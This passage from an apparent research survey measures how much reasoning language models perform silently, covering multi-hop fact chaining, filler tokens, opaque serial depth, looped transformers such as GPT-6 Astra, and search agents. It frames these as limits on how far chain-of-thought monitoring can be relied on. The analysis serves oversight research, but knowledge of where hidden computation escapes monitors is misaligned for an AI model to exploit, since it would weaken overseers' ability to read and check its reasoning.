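Only the second step mattered in the end, because of what the upper layers have to do during training. When the network trains on the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers retrieve "Showing" by about the fifth layer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the fifth layer holds "Hay" instead, and the upper layers have to find the birthplace themselves. If Hay's birthplace never appeared in a chain during training, the upper layers have not learned to do this.

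Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this account. A linear formula could predict the network's final activations from its fifth-layer activations almost perfectly for single facts, but noticeably less well for two-hop questions. So the upper layers do very little with a single fact and more when they combine two. The researchers also replaced the fifth-layer activation for a bridge entity with the activation for the same entity from an unrelated fact. As training went on, the network gave the right answer after this swap more often, in step with its accuracy on the kinds of question it could learn. This shows that it had come to represent the entity in the same way wherever it appeared.

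The researchers' best evidence comes from fixing the failure. They continued training only the upper layers, on the 5% of facts that had never appeared in chains, and supplied each fact as a pair of internal activations instead of as text. Accuracy on the failing kinds of question rose substantially, even though this training included no further two-hop questions. Running the activations through the same layers twice, as a looped transformer does, also fixed most of the failure.

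This account fits a pattern in Balesni and colleagues' results that they left for later work to explain. When Nadia's favorite language was invented and Scala's release year was real, the second step used a fact from pretraining, and the network had probably met many such facts in text that required some chaining. When the whole chain was invented, Hay's birthplace had appeared only by itself. The account also explains why rewarding the network for finding Hay did not help. If it is right, combining a real first fact with an invented second one should fail. Balesni and colleagues did not test that order in their mixed experiment, so their conclusion that one natural fact is enough goes further than their evidence.

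A small network trained on symbols is very different from GPT-4o, and nobody can inspect a commercial model's pretraining text to check which facts appeared in chains. But *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reached a similar explanation for fine-tuned facts in a different way, which makes the explanation more likely to apply outside the toy setting.

### How much practice chaining takes

If upper layers have to learn to use each fact as a second step, the amount of training matters. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, each with twenty relations to others, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data included every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of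 Jennifer?". They then tested the model on held-out questions.

With 20,000 training questions, the network reached 99.9% accuracy on two-hop questions but only 2.5% on three-hop questions. It needed 200,000 three-hop questions to reach 94.6%. Four-hop questions required two million, and one million gave only 6.3%. In a smaller world of 250 people and ten relations, three-hop questions required five times as much training data as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions required twenty times as much. Training on shorter chains before longer ones reduced these requirements considerably, but they still grew steeply with the number of hops.

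Two increases are weak evidence for an exponential law, but another experiment suggests why the amount of data needed would grow so fast. With twenty relations, there are 400 ways to combine two of them, 8,000 ways to combine three and 160,000 ways to combine four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of the four-hop questions, the network learned the task from the original 20,000 examples. As they allowed more relations in those steps, the amount of data it needed rose sharply again. The amount of data needed therefore depends much more on the variety of possible combinations than on the length of the chain.

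Ordinary text offers this variety very unevenly, because writers constantly combine some relations, such as a person's country and that country's capital, and hardly ever combine others. A model that learned from such text would be good at some kinds of two-hop question and very bad at others, much like the gap between countries and years in SOCRATES. Yao and colleagues also found that their four-hop network worked out the bridge entities one after another, from lower layers to higher ones, and they argue mathematically that this method needs more layers for longer chains.

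### Real facts that seldom appear together

Greenblatt paired unrelated real facts to avoid both the shortcuts that real questions allow and the unnatural way models acquire invented facts. In many of his questions, the answer to one part is a number that completes the next part, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" A third step might ask for the winner's year of birth. He chose questions with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also left out steps that hardly count as separate look-ups, such as getting from "17th US president" to "Andrew Johnson", because a model might treat the description as another name for the person.

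Before the main test, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Its failures without written reasoning were therefore seldom due to a missing fact. The table gives the scores of some of the models he tested when they had to answer immediately, with and without the count to 300 as filler.

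| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best of several prompts) | 9.7% | | 3.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Every model he tested scored at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro gave a little over 40% fewer correct answers on three hops than on two. Another drop of the same proportion would have left it at about 19% on four hops, but it did much worse, so a fixed risk of error at each step does not seem to fully explain the decline. Running out of layers would have this effect, though the test cannot show that it was the cause.

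The Gemini scores need some caution because Greenblatt could not turn off the model's reasoning. He used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and it might have let Gemini reason without returning the reasoning. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance results on four hops are good evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that could write out its steps ought to have done well there. He also limited replies to twenty tokens, which leaves little space for reasoning, and raising the limit changed little. However, writing the opening of Gemini's reply for it may have lowered its scores, because this put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

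The results also depend on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt chose facts that he considered better known, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it recalls award winners unusually well and the easier set did not include them. Changing the examples in the prompt may also have affected Gemini's behaviour. Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5 on this test.

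In a related test, based on two questions that Leo Gao had posed with his 2023 prediction, Greenblatt compared how well models look up facts in parallel and in sequence. The easier questions asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these right with filler, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. The harder questions asked for the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, and the scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. A network can retrieve the two numbers at the same time, but it cannot look up the element until it has added them.

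Chaining is much easier when the model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the possible facts for each step and repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt. It answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) includes scores on a test called "N-hop lookup", which, judging by its name, is probably similar. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, got 63% on it without CoT. Its successor GPT-6 Astra got 100%, on chains of up to ten steps. Such a score is weak evidence of how well a model can chain facts that it must first recall.

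### What a row of dots adds

In Greenblatt's tests, a model's score nearly doubled when the prompt included a count to 300. The model did not choose the numbers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much, and the gains grew smoothly with more filler or repetition.

Brauer and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task asked for the last letter in the name of a capital, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Adding a row of dots after such questions raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2. Replacing the dots with counting worked about as well for DeepSeek V3. On a simpler sum, the alphabet also worked about as well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model cannot process a question it has not yet received.

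With dots present, the answer position attended less to the question and more to the dots, which drew on the question. The researchers read the activations at each layer as if they were the network's final output and looked for the numbers the problem required. For a sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers, one number appeared over the first few dots and the other over later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so at least on this task, the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

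The activations over the dots also influence the answer. Brauer and colleagues took problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer typically rose from about 96th to about 11th among the candidates. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, so the dots carry only part of the computation.

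Extra dots give the network more positions to work in, but each position still has the same number of layers. Brauer and colleagues compared dots with written reasoning on systems of equations. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler, but spread over more positions. Filler therefore seems to make a model more reliable at what it can already do in one pass. This would fit Greenblatt's results, in which filler raised scores on two- and three-hop questions but did not get any model clearly above chance on four-hop questions.

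Filler helped Qwen 3, a comparably large open model, only slightly on the letter task and not at all on sums. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, produced filler itself in 71% of attempts after seeing examples. When it did, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting. For anyone who relies on reading what a model writes, filler a model produces itself matters more than filler a tester supplies.

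### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence on more recent models is a small, informal test by Rohan Subramani (2026). *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts, most of them questions Subramani made up. He told the models to give the final answer in their first token and ran each prompt at least twenty times per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

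Four of his questions have the same answer but get progressively harder. The easiest starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. The second describes Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube. The third also replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the hardest also replaces Ulm with the city where Albert Einstein was born.

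| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Having to recall Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. The length of the chain therefore seems to matter a good deal, as well as how well known each fact is. Subramani estimates that when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact, Astra can handle about four or five hops and Sol two or three.

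These percentages come from repeated attempts at a single question, so they measure how reliably a model answers that question, not what share of such questions it can answer, and they can't be compared with Greenblatt's scores. Subramani also allows that Astra may skip steps in some questions. He is fairly sure that it did no hidden reasoning, because OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens and the model still got the hardest questions wrong. Astra's advantage is large and consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, since Subramani had only just invented many of the questions.

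OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that this helps it combine stored facts. A network that runs its activations through the same layers again gets another chance to look up a fact after it has found the bridge entity. Biran's team gave their models a similar chance by hand.

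## How much can a model work out before it writes anything, and what sets the bound?

Questions about stored facts test both whether the network can find each fact in the right layer and whether it has enough layers left for the next step. A maths problem or puzzle puts most of what the model needs in the prompt, so having enough layers matters more. Researchers have worked out from a network's design how long a chain of operations it can perform between one token and the next. They have also made models answer without chain of thought and asked how long the same tasks would take a person.

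### Counting the steps in one forward pass

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, call the amount a model can work out before it writes anything its opaque serial depth. They measure it by circuit depth instead of the number of layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. Circuit depth comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They treat the network as a circuit in which each node does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a fixed function to one. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output.

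One example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums) and applies a function (one step). The output needs one step to multiply and two to add, so the total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Adding *n* numbers this way takes about log₂ *n* steps, so doubling the list adds only one step.

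Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two points in a computation that people can read, with no readable point in between. Researchers choose which points count as readable, normally the input and output tokens. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one. It excludes circuits of enormous size, because otherwise a giant table with the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow version of any network. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible, so researchers count the steps in the network as built, which gives an upper bound.

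For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, $D$ numbers in the activation at each position and $T$ tokens of text, this depth grows as

$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

where $O$ means "in proportion to, ignoring constants". Each layer has to add up lists of up to $T$ and up to $D$ numbers, and the layers run one after another. More layers therefore increase the depth directly, while longer texts and wider layers hardly change it.

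Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each accepts. They got 4,490 steps for the model with one billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Text length contributes only 340 of the larger model's steps. An automatic version of the method gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with about as many weights in use. The comparison is loose, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and the automatic method assumed a much shorter text, but it shows that size is a poor guide to depth.

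Sheffield and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give a simple approximation for ordinary transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the activations, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 (2¹³), reading a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer takes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so the whole model takes 60 × 86 = 5,160. This total can't be compared with the Gemma figures, because Sheffield and colleagues let each node compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which reduces the number of steps for some calculations.

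A depth of 5,160 allows fewer than 5,160 steps of reasoning. In this example, 69 of the 86 operations in each layer's depth add up long lists of numbers. A network may also need several layers to look up one fact, so a few thousand operations may allow only a handful of reasoning steps that depend on each other. The depth is an upper limit, and a network may not have learned to use all of it.

It is hard to say which tasks a given ceiling rules out. Complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that are solvable in a reasonable time. One example, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose results are uncertain. But such results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't show that a particular plan needs more than 5,160 steps. *How concerned should we be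 about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online post from September 2026, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had asked specialists in circuit complexity. They agreed that a limit on depth is only useful if it is very low. Irving called a limit in the hundreds, by which he probably meant layers, "a fake bound". Opaque serial depth is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for proving that a model can't have had a particular thought.

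### Why a written token resets the count

Each forward pass needs only the fixed weights and the text so far. In practice, the software saves activations from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, and later positions read them through attention. This doesn't lengthen the longest path of computation, because a layer can only read what lower layers computed. A path can move up through the layers or across to a later token, but it can return to a lower layer only through a written token.

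A thousand-token answer takes a thousand forward passes, so the whole computation can be about a thousand times as deep as a single pass, but people can read an intermediate result after each pass. Filler tokens that a tester supplies contain no results from late layers, so they add almost no depth.

The count restarts at each token only because people can supposedly understand the token, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of "understandable". They suggest testing whether the text lets people answer questions about the model's reasoning, and looking at what training rewarded. Pretraining on human writing gives words their ordinary meanings, but reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers, can push a chain of thought towards any text that leads to those answers, even if people can't understand it.

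Sheffield and colleagues use a more specific and fairly permissive rule based on how developers built the model. Written tokens restart the count if the model learned their meanings in pretraining and developers have neither added a new kind of output nor changed the model to read the tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect this, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable. Developers can therefore work out the depth before they train a model, which helps them choose a design. The drawback is that the rule gives the same depth whether or not the chain of thought is readable.

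### Designs that do more work between tokens

Several designs let information travel further without passing through text. The table below applies them to the 60-layer example, where the rules of Sheffield and colleagues give a number.

| Design | What continues without being written as text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One run through the layers | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, two loops | Two runs through the same layers | 10,320 |
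| Continuous latent chain of thought, 100 steps | The final activations of each pass, which become the next input | 516,000 |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that moves from each token to the next | Grows as $O((L+T)\log D)$ |
| Memory stored as activations | Anything the model saves and reads again later | No fixed limit |

A looped transformer that runs twice through 60 layers has the same depth as a transformer with 120 different layers, but needs only half as many weights. The developer may also be able to change the number of loops after training.

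In a recurrent network, an older design, the hidden state can carry a computation from the first token of a text to the last without passing through the words the network writes along the way. The depth of the computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in an ordinary transformer it grows only with the logarithm of the length. At 131,072 tokens, the length matters far more than the 60 layers.

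Continuous latent chain of thought lets a model work out more before it writes anything. In COCONUT, a version Meta researchers proposed in 2024, the activations at the end of one pass, rather than words, become the input to the next. If nobody can read those activations, the total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that tools for translating activations into words might make some of them readable, which would lower the total.

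A model can also summarise its own context, keep written notes or exchange written messages with other models without adding opaque depth, because the count restarts at each token. Text diffusion models revise a whole passage over many rounds, but their opaque depth is still that of a single pass if the draft after each round counts as readable.

Depth has increased slowly among models with published weights. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The recent Kimi K3 is unusually deep for its number of layers, and they are somewhat concerned by the design changes that caused this. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scores high, but they attribute this to a flaw in their definition, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of tiny operations that use very little computing power.

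Looping could increase depth much faster, but it isn't clear how well it works at scale. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written survey of published looped models, which had mostly not been checked against the papers. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, could run 64 loops after training. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest looped model published by July 2026, used two. Another group found that simple looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and broke down at nine, although a stabilised version could train with twelve. The survey suggests that a few loops currently make the best use of computing power, but nobody has published a test of many loops in a leading model.

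### How long would the same task take a person?

Depth shows what a design allows, and only tests can show what a model does with it. The most common summary of such tests is the no-CoT time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without CoT. Researchers collect tasks of many kinds and estimate how long each would take a person. They then make the model answer immediately, correct its scores for lucky guesses, and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

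$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $a$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$, the chance is one half. A horizon of three minutes therefore means that the model gets about half of three-minute tasks right. It doesn't mean that the model thinks for three minutes, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

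*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, the researchers ran Astra on 37 tests, 31 with single-token answers and six with longer outputs, such as computer code. They told Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. Earlier in 2026, the same team had forecast that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by 2030.

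The table shows some of the scores behind this estimate. In ARC-AGI tests, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. KenKen is a number puzzle similar to sudoku.

| Test, answered without CoT | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
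| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chained look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Across the suite's 26 tests of maths, science, abstract reasoning, puzzles, language and computing, Astra scored about 23 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on average and did at least as well on 25. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers gave Astra a different instruction, which helped it answer without reasoning, and asked it each question once rather than eight times. Those differences seem too small to explain a rise from 1% to 55%, so the improvement is much more certain than the exact horizon.

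### Why Astra's time horizon is hard to pin down

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. A test that a model almost always passes can't show how long a task must be before the model starts to fail, and the suite has too few long tasks to make up for this. The researchers fitted the curve to the real results from the 31 single-token tests and got a horizon of 2.5 hours and a very small $a$ of about 0.28.

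These numbers can't be right for long tasks. If $h$ is 2.5 hours and $a$ is 0.28, the formula implies that Astra could answer immediately about 42% of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and 27% of those that take 96 hours. The curve is almost flat because it was fitted to little data from tasks that Astra fails.

To correct for this, the researchers added ten hypothetical tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon dropped from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The upper end of the published range therefore depends heavily on assumed results.

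One commenter asked what evidence supported the assumption, given that the fitted curve didn't predict zero on long tasks. A member of the team replied that the curve is uninformative when so many tests are saturated. The team also notes that Astra does badly on some short puzzles, such as KenKen and sudoku, so it would surely fail on longer ones. This makes near-zero scores plausible for long puzzles but is weaker evidence about other kinds of long task.

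The median estimate depends on which hypothetical tests are added. It was 1.6 hours with a single added test of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes with twenty added tests starting at one hour. Removing the saturated tests and adding nothing gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this method discards the tasks Astra is best at. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes, which fits the middle of the range but is based only on maths problems.

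The horizon also varies greatly with the type of task, from about 15 seconds for KenKen to 1.5 minutes for sudoku, 6 minutes for ARC-AGI-2 and 24 minutes for competition maths. The median was about four minutes across the 16 tests that allowed a usable separate estimate. (The post gives two to three minutes, but the values it lists give a higher median.) According to one of the post's notes, this median is the figure to compare with GPT-5.5's three minutes, which would mean that Astra had hardly improved. But the median leaves out every saturated test, so it understates Astra's ability.

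GPT-5.5's horizon is also uncertain. Its interval runs from under one minute to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range the team gives for Astra. The horizons alone could not prove that Astra is better, but the two models' scores on the same tests make that clear.

Adding filler tokens (a count to 500) after the question raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points, and a count to 1,000 helped no more. Filler also raised its scores on graduate-level science and on a test called "hash" by about four points each. Since filler hardly changes opaque serial depth, depth can't be the only limit on how much a model works out silently. Astra seems to benefit from more positions to work in, at least up to a point.

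### What is known about Astra's design

The Information, a technology news site, reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI has not published the design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reported that OpenAI researchers criticised the story for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more details later. His statement gives a rough limit on depth but doesn't mention loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, says that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but does not discuss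 looping.

Astra still writes a chain of thought when its settings allow it. If the report is right, looping adds computation before each token of that chain of thought.

Pachocki's limit is also hard to interpret because OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from the same statement that Astra uses three or four loops, and neither estimate has firmer evidence behind it.

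Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable loop count that is currently set low. He asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the count, perhaps with a little more training, and whether the design makes it natural to build much deeper models next. To make an ordinary transformer deeper, its developer has to train every extra layer. Huginn, a small looped model, can run with more loops than it usually had in training, but other looped models became unpredictable when researchers tried this.

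Extra depth could account for Astra's improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions experiments on open models in which the no-CoT time horizon doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about 6, and tripling them by about 18. GPT-5.5's 3-minute horizon would then become about 19 or 55 minutes, both within the estimated range for Astra.

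This match is weak evidence, though, because the range for Astra is so wide that many explanations would fit it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the depth doubled or tripled. According to the post, the 1.3 figure also comes from experiments with several confounding factors, and looping through the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Pachocki has offered a different explanation for the general trend. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay he published three days after Astra's release, he wrote that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. He did not mention looping. On this account, a network of the same depth could do more in one pass because it had learned to use its layers better.

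The scores don't clearly favor either explanation. Some of the largest gains were on tasks that seem to need many dependent steps, such as ARC-AGI and chained look-ups, as one would expect if depth was the cause. But sudoku also needs many dependent steps, and Astra's score there rose by only six points. Its score rose by 25 points on graduate-level science, where broad knowledge from pretraining should help a great deal. The most direct test would be to compare one model's scores without CoT at different numbers of loops, but OpenAI has not published this for Astra.

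## What changes when the model can search?

Looping gives a network another chance to look up a fact before it writes anything, and a search tool gives an ordinary network similar chances through text. When a model fails a question from memory but answers it with search, three things have changed at once. The fact it needed is now in the prompt, where attention can read it directly. The intermediate result, such as the name of Russ's spouse, is written down, so later passes can start from it. The model has also done much more computation, because every token in a query, search result or note gives the network another position to work in.

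Success with a tool doesn't show which of these changes mattered. If having the fact in the prompt was enough, the model could reason well and had only failed to recall the fact. If the model needed to write the intermediate result, its latent reasoning is still limited, and the agent gets around that limit by writing text that people can read. If extra computation was enough, filler text such as a row of dots might have worked as well.

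### Two questions followed through a search agent

Suppose the only page about an invented musical work contains the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". An agent asked "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" searches for "Abyssal Melodies composer". The search software looks up these words in an index, which in its simplest form lists every page that contains a given word. The index lists the page under "Abyssal", "Melodies" and "Hawthorne", so the software can find it as easily from the title as from the composer's name. Training a model on the same sentence would have strengthened only the link from the name to the title.

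The software then adds the sentence to the prompt. In the next forward pass, the model has both the question and the sentence in its input and only has to pick out the name.

The two-hop question takes more steps. The agent writes "Russ spouse" and reads "Russ is married to Hay". It then writes "Hay birthplace", reads "Hay was born in Showing" and answers "Showing". One query would probably not be enough, because the page about Hay's birth doesn't mention Russ, and the agent can't search for Hay until it learns that Hay is Russ's spouse. The tool splits the question into two single look-ups, so no forward pass has to find one fact and use it to find another. It no longer matters whether the network stores Hay's birthplace in an early or late layer, because the agent reads it from the page.

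The idea is older than today's agents. Ofir Press and others, who named the compositionality gap, also had models write out follow-up questions and answer them one at a time, a method they called self-ask. Because the questions had a fixed format, software could pick them out and send them to a search engine instead of leaving the model to answer from memory.

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a modern test along these lines, built from 7,205 computer science papers. The agent gets one paper and a multiple-choice question, and has to follow citations to find the answer in one or two other papers. It has seven tools, including a keyword search, one that opens a section of a paper, and one that only writes a private note. The note gives the model somewhere to write, which most search agents already have between queries, but it adds no facts and changes nothing in the environment.

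### Written steps and extra computation without the fact

Chain of thought gives a model written steps and extra computation but no new facts. That is usually enough for two-hop questions, as it was for the four models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts.

Reversal is harder to repair this way because the model must recall the missing name from its weights before it can write it down. *RECALL* (2025) notes, citing work from 2024, that the reversal curse persists in models that can write a chain of thought. But on the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, nearly closing the gap between them.

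However, reasoning mostly recovered facts that the models had already stored. In models trained to reason, it let them correctly produce 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. GPT-5's training data probably contained many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. When a model has only seen "A is B", its weights may not contain "B is A" for reasoning to recover, as the probability tests on GPT-3 suggested.

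Extra computation helps recall even when the additional text is meaningless. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 short factual questions, about 90% of which need only one fact. The model got 20.6% right with reasoning switched off. Replacing its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised the score to 26.2%. With its real reasoning, it got 27.9%, so the meaningless text accounted for about three quarters of the gain. On another set of questions, the scores for the same three conditions were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Writing "Let me think." once helped less than repeating it, so the gain didn't come just from switching on the reasoning mode.

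However, when the researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question, the model reached more right answers with real reasoning than with filler of any length, and filler beyond about 2,000 tokens began to lower the results on the first set of questions. The content of the reasoning also helps, because the model writes down related facts. Without reasoning, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When the researchers added a list of facts from its own reasoning to the prompt, including the first nine kings but not the tenth, it gave the right name with reasoning still off.

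False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the 1,000 factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Search should make this kind of error less common because it can supply related facts from a source the model did not write, though web pages can be wrong too.

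### The fact without written steps

Putting a fact in the prompt almost completely fixes a model's failure to reverse it, even when the model must answer immediately. The smallest GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues tested, with 350 million weights, could reverse facts in its prompt after three worked examples.

Two-hop questions are less straightforward. *Physics of Language Models* tested dozens of models trained from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on a problem of seven short sentences. Three sentences give the birth years of, for example, Anna, Ben and Carl. Three more link other people to them, as in "Dora was born in the same year as Ben". The last asks for Dora's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

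Most of the models stayed within five points of that. Only the transformers with eight billion weights did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the problem. The same models were almost perfect at a simpler problem, in which five sentences give five people's birth years and the question asks for one. So they could find a fact in the prompt, but most could not use one fact to find the next.

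The models date from 2025, are far smaller than leading ones, and were not fine-tuned. The researcher recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, so he seems to attribute the failure to training. Stronger models do better. Opus 4.5 chained two and three hops perfectly when Greenblatt repeated tables of the facts in its prompt, though this took little more than matching identical strings across tables.

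A capable model can therefore chain facts in its prompt without writing out the steps, while a small one often cannot. An agent doesn't need this ability, because it can write down the intermediate answer, "Hay", before it continues.

### The search tool without the fact

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave agents hard web-research questions and a fixed library of documents, but deleted every document that supported an answer. The agents could still write queries, read the remaining results and reason at length.

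Without tools, six models averaged 26.1%, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With the reduced library, they averaged 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Writing and extra computation therefore can't by themselves explain how agents succeed on these questions. The test can't rule out that they help, because some of the remaining documents were misleading and may have drawn agents away from answers they would otherwise have given.

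The table below groups measured results by the four test conditions. They come from different models and questions, so only large differences mean much.

| Condition | Reversal | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Closed-book, immediate answer | GPT-3: 0.1% or less on invented facts. GPT-5: 74% on Wikipedia facts, against 82.9% in the original order | GPT-4o and three others: chance level on invented facts. Gemini 3 Pro: 46% on real facts |
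| (b) Closed-book with CoT | GPT-5: two points behind the original order on Wikipedia facts | GPT-4o and three others: good scores on invented facts. Opus 4.5: 96.8% on real facts, over two to four hops |
| (c) Facts in the prompt, immediate answer | GPT-3: 96.7% to 100% | Base models with up to 8 billion weights: about 33% to 50%, where guessing gives 33%. Opus 4.5: 100% with repeated tables |
| (d) Search and CoT together | No direct test. Nearest case: several models rose from under 2% to between 28% and 43% on *LiveBrowseComp* | Gemini 3 Pro: 97% on Park and colleagues' questions that need two papers, once it had read both |

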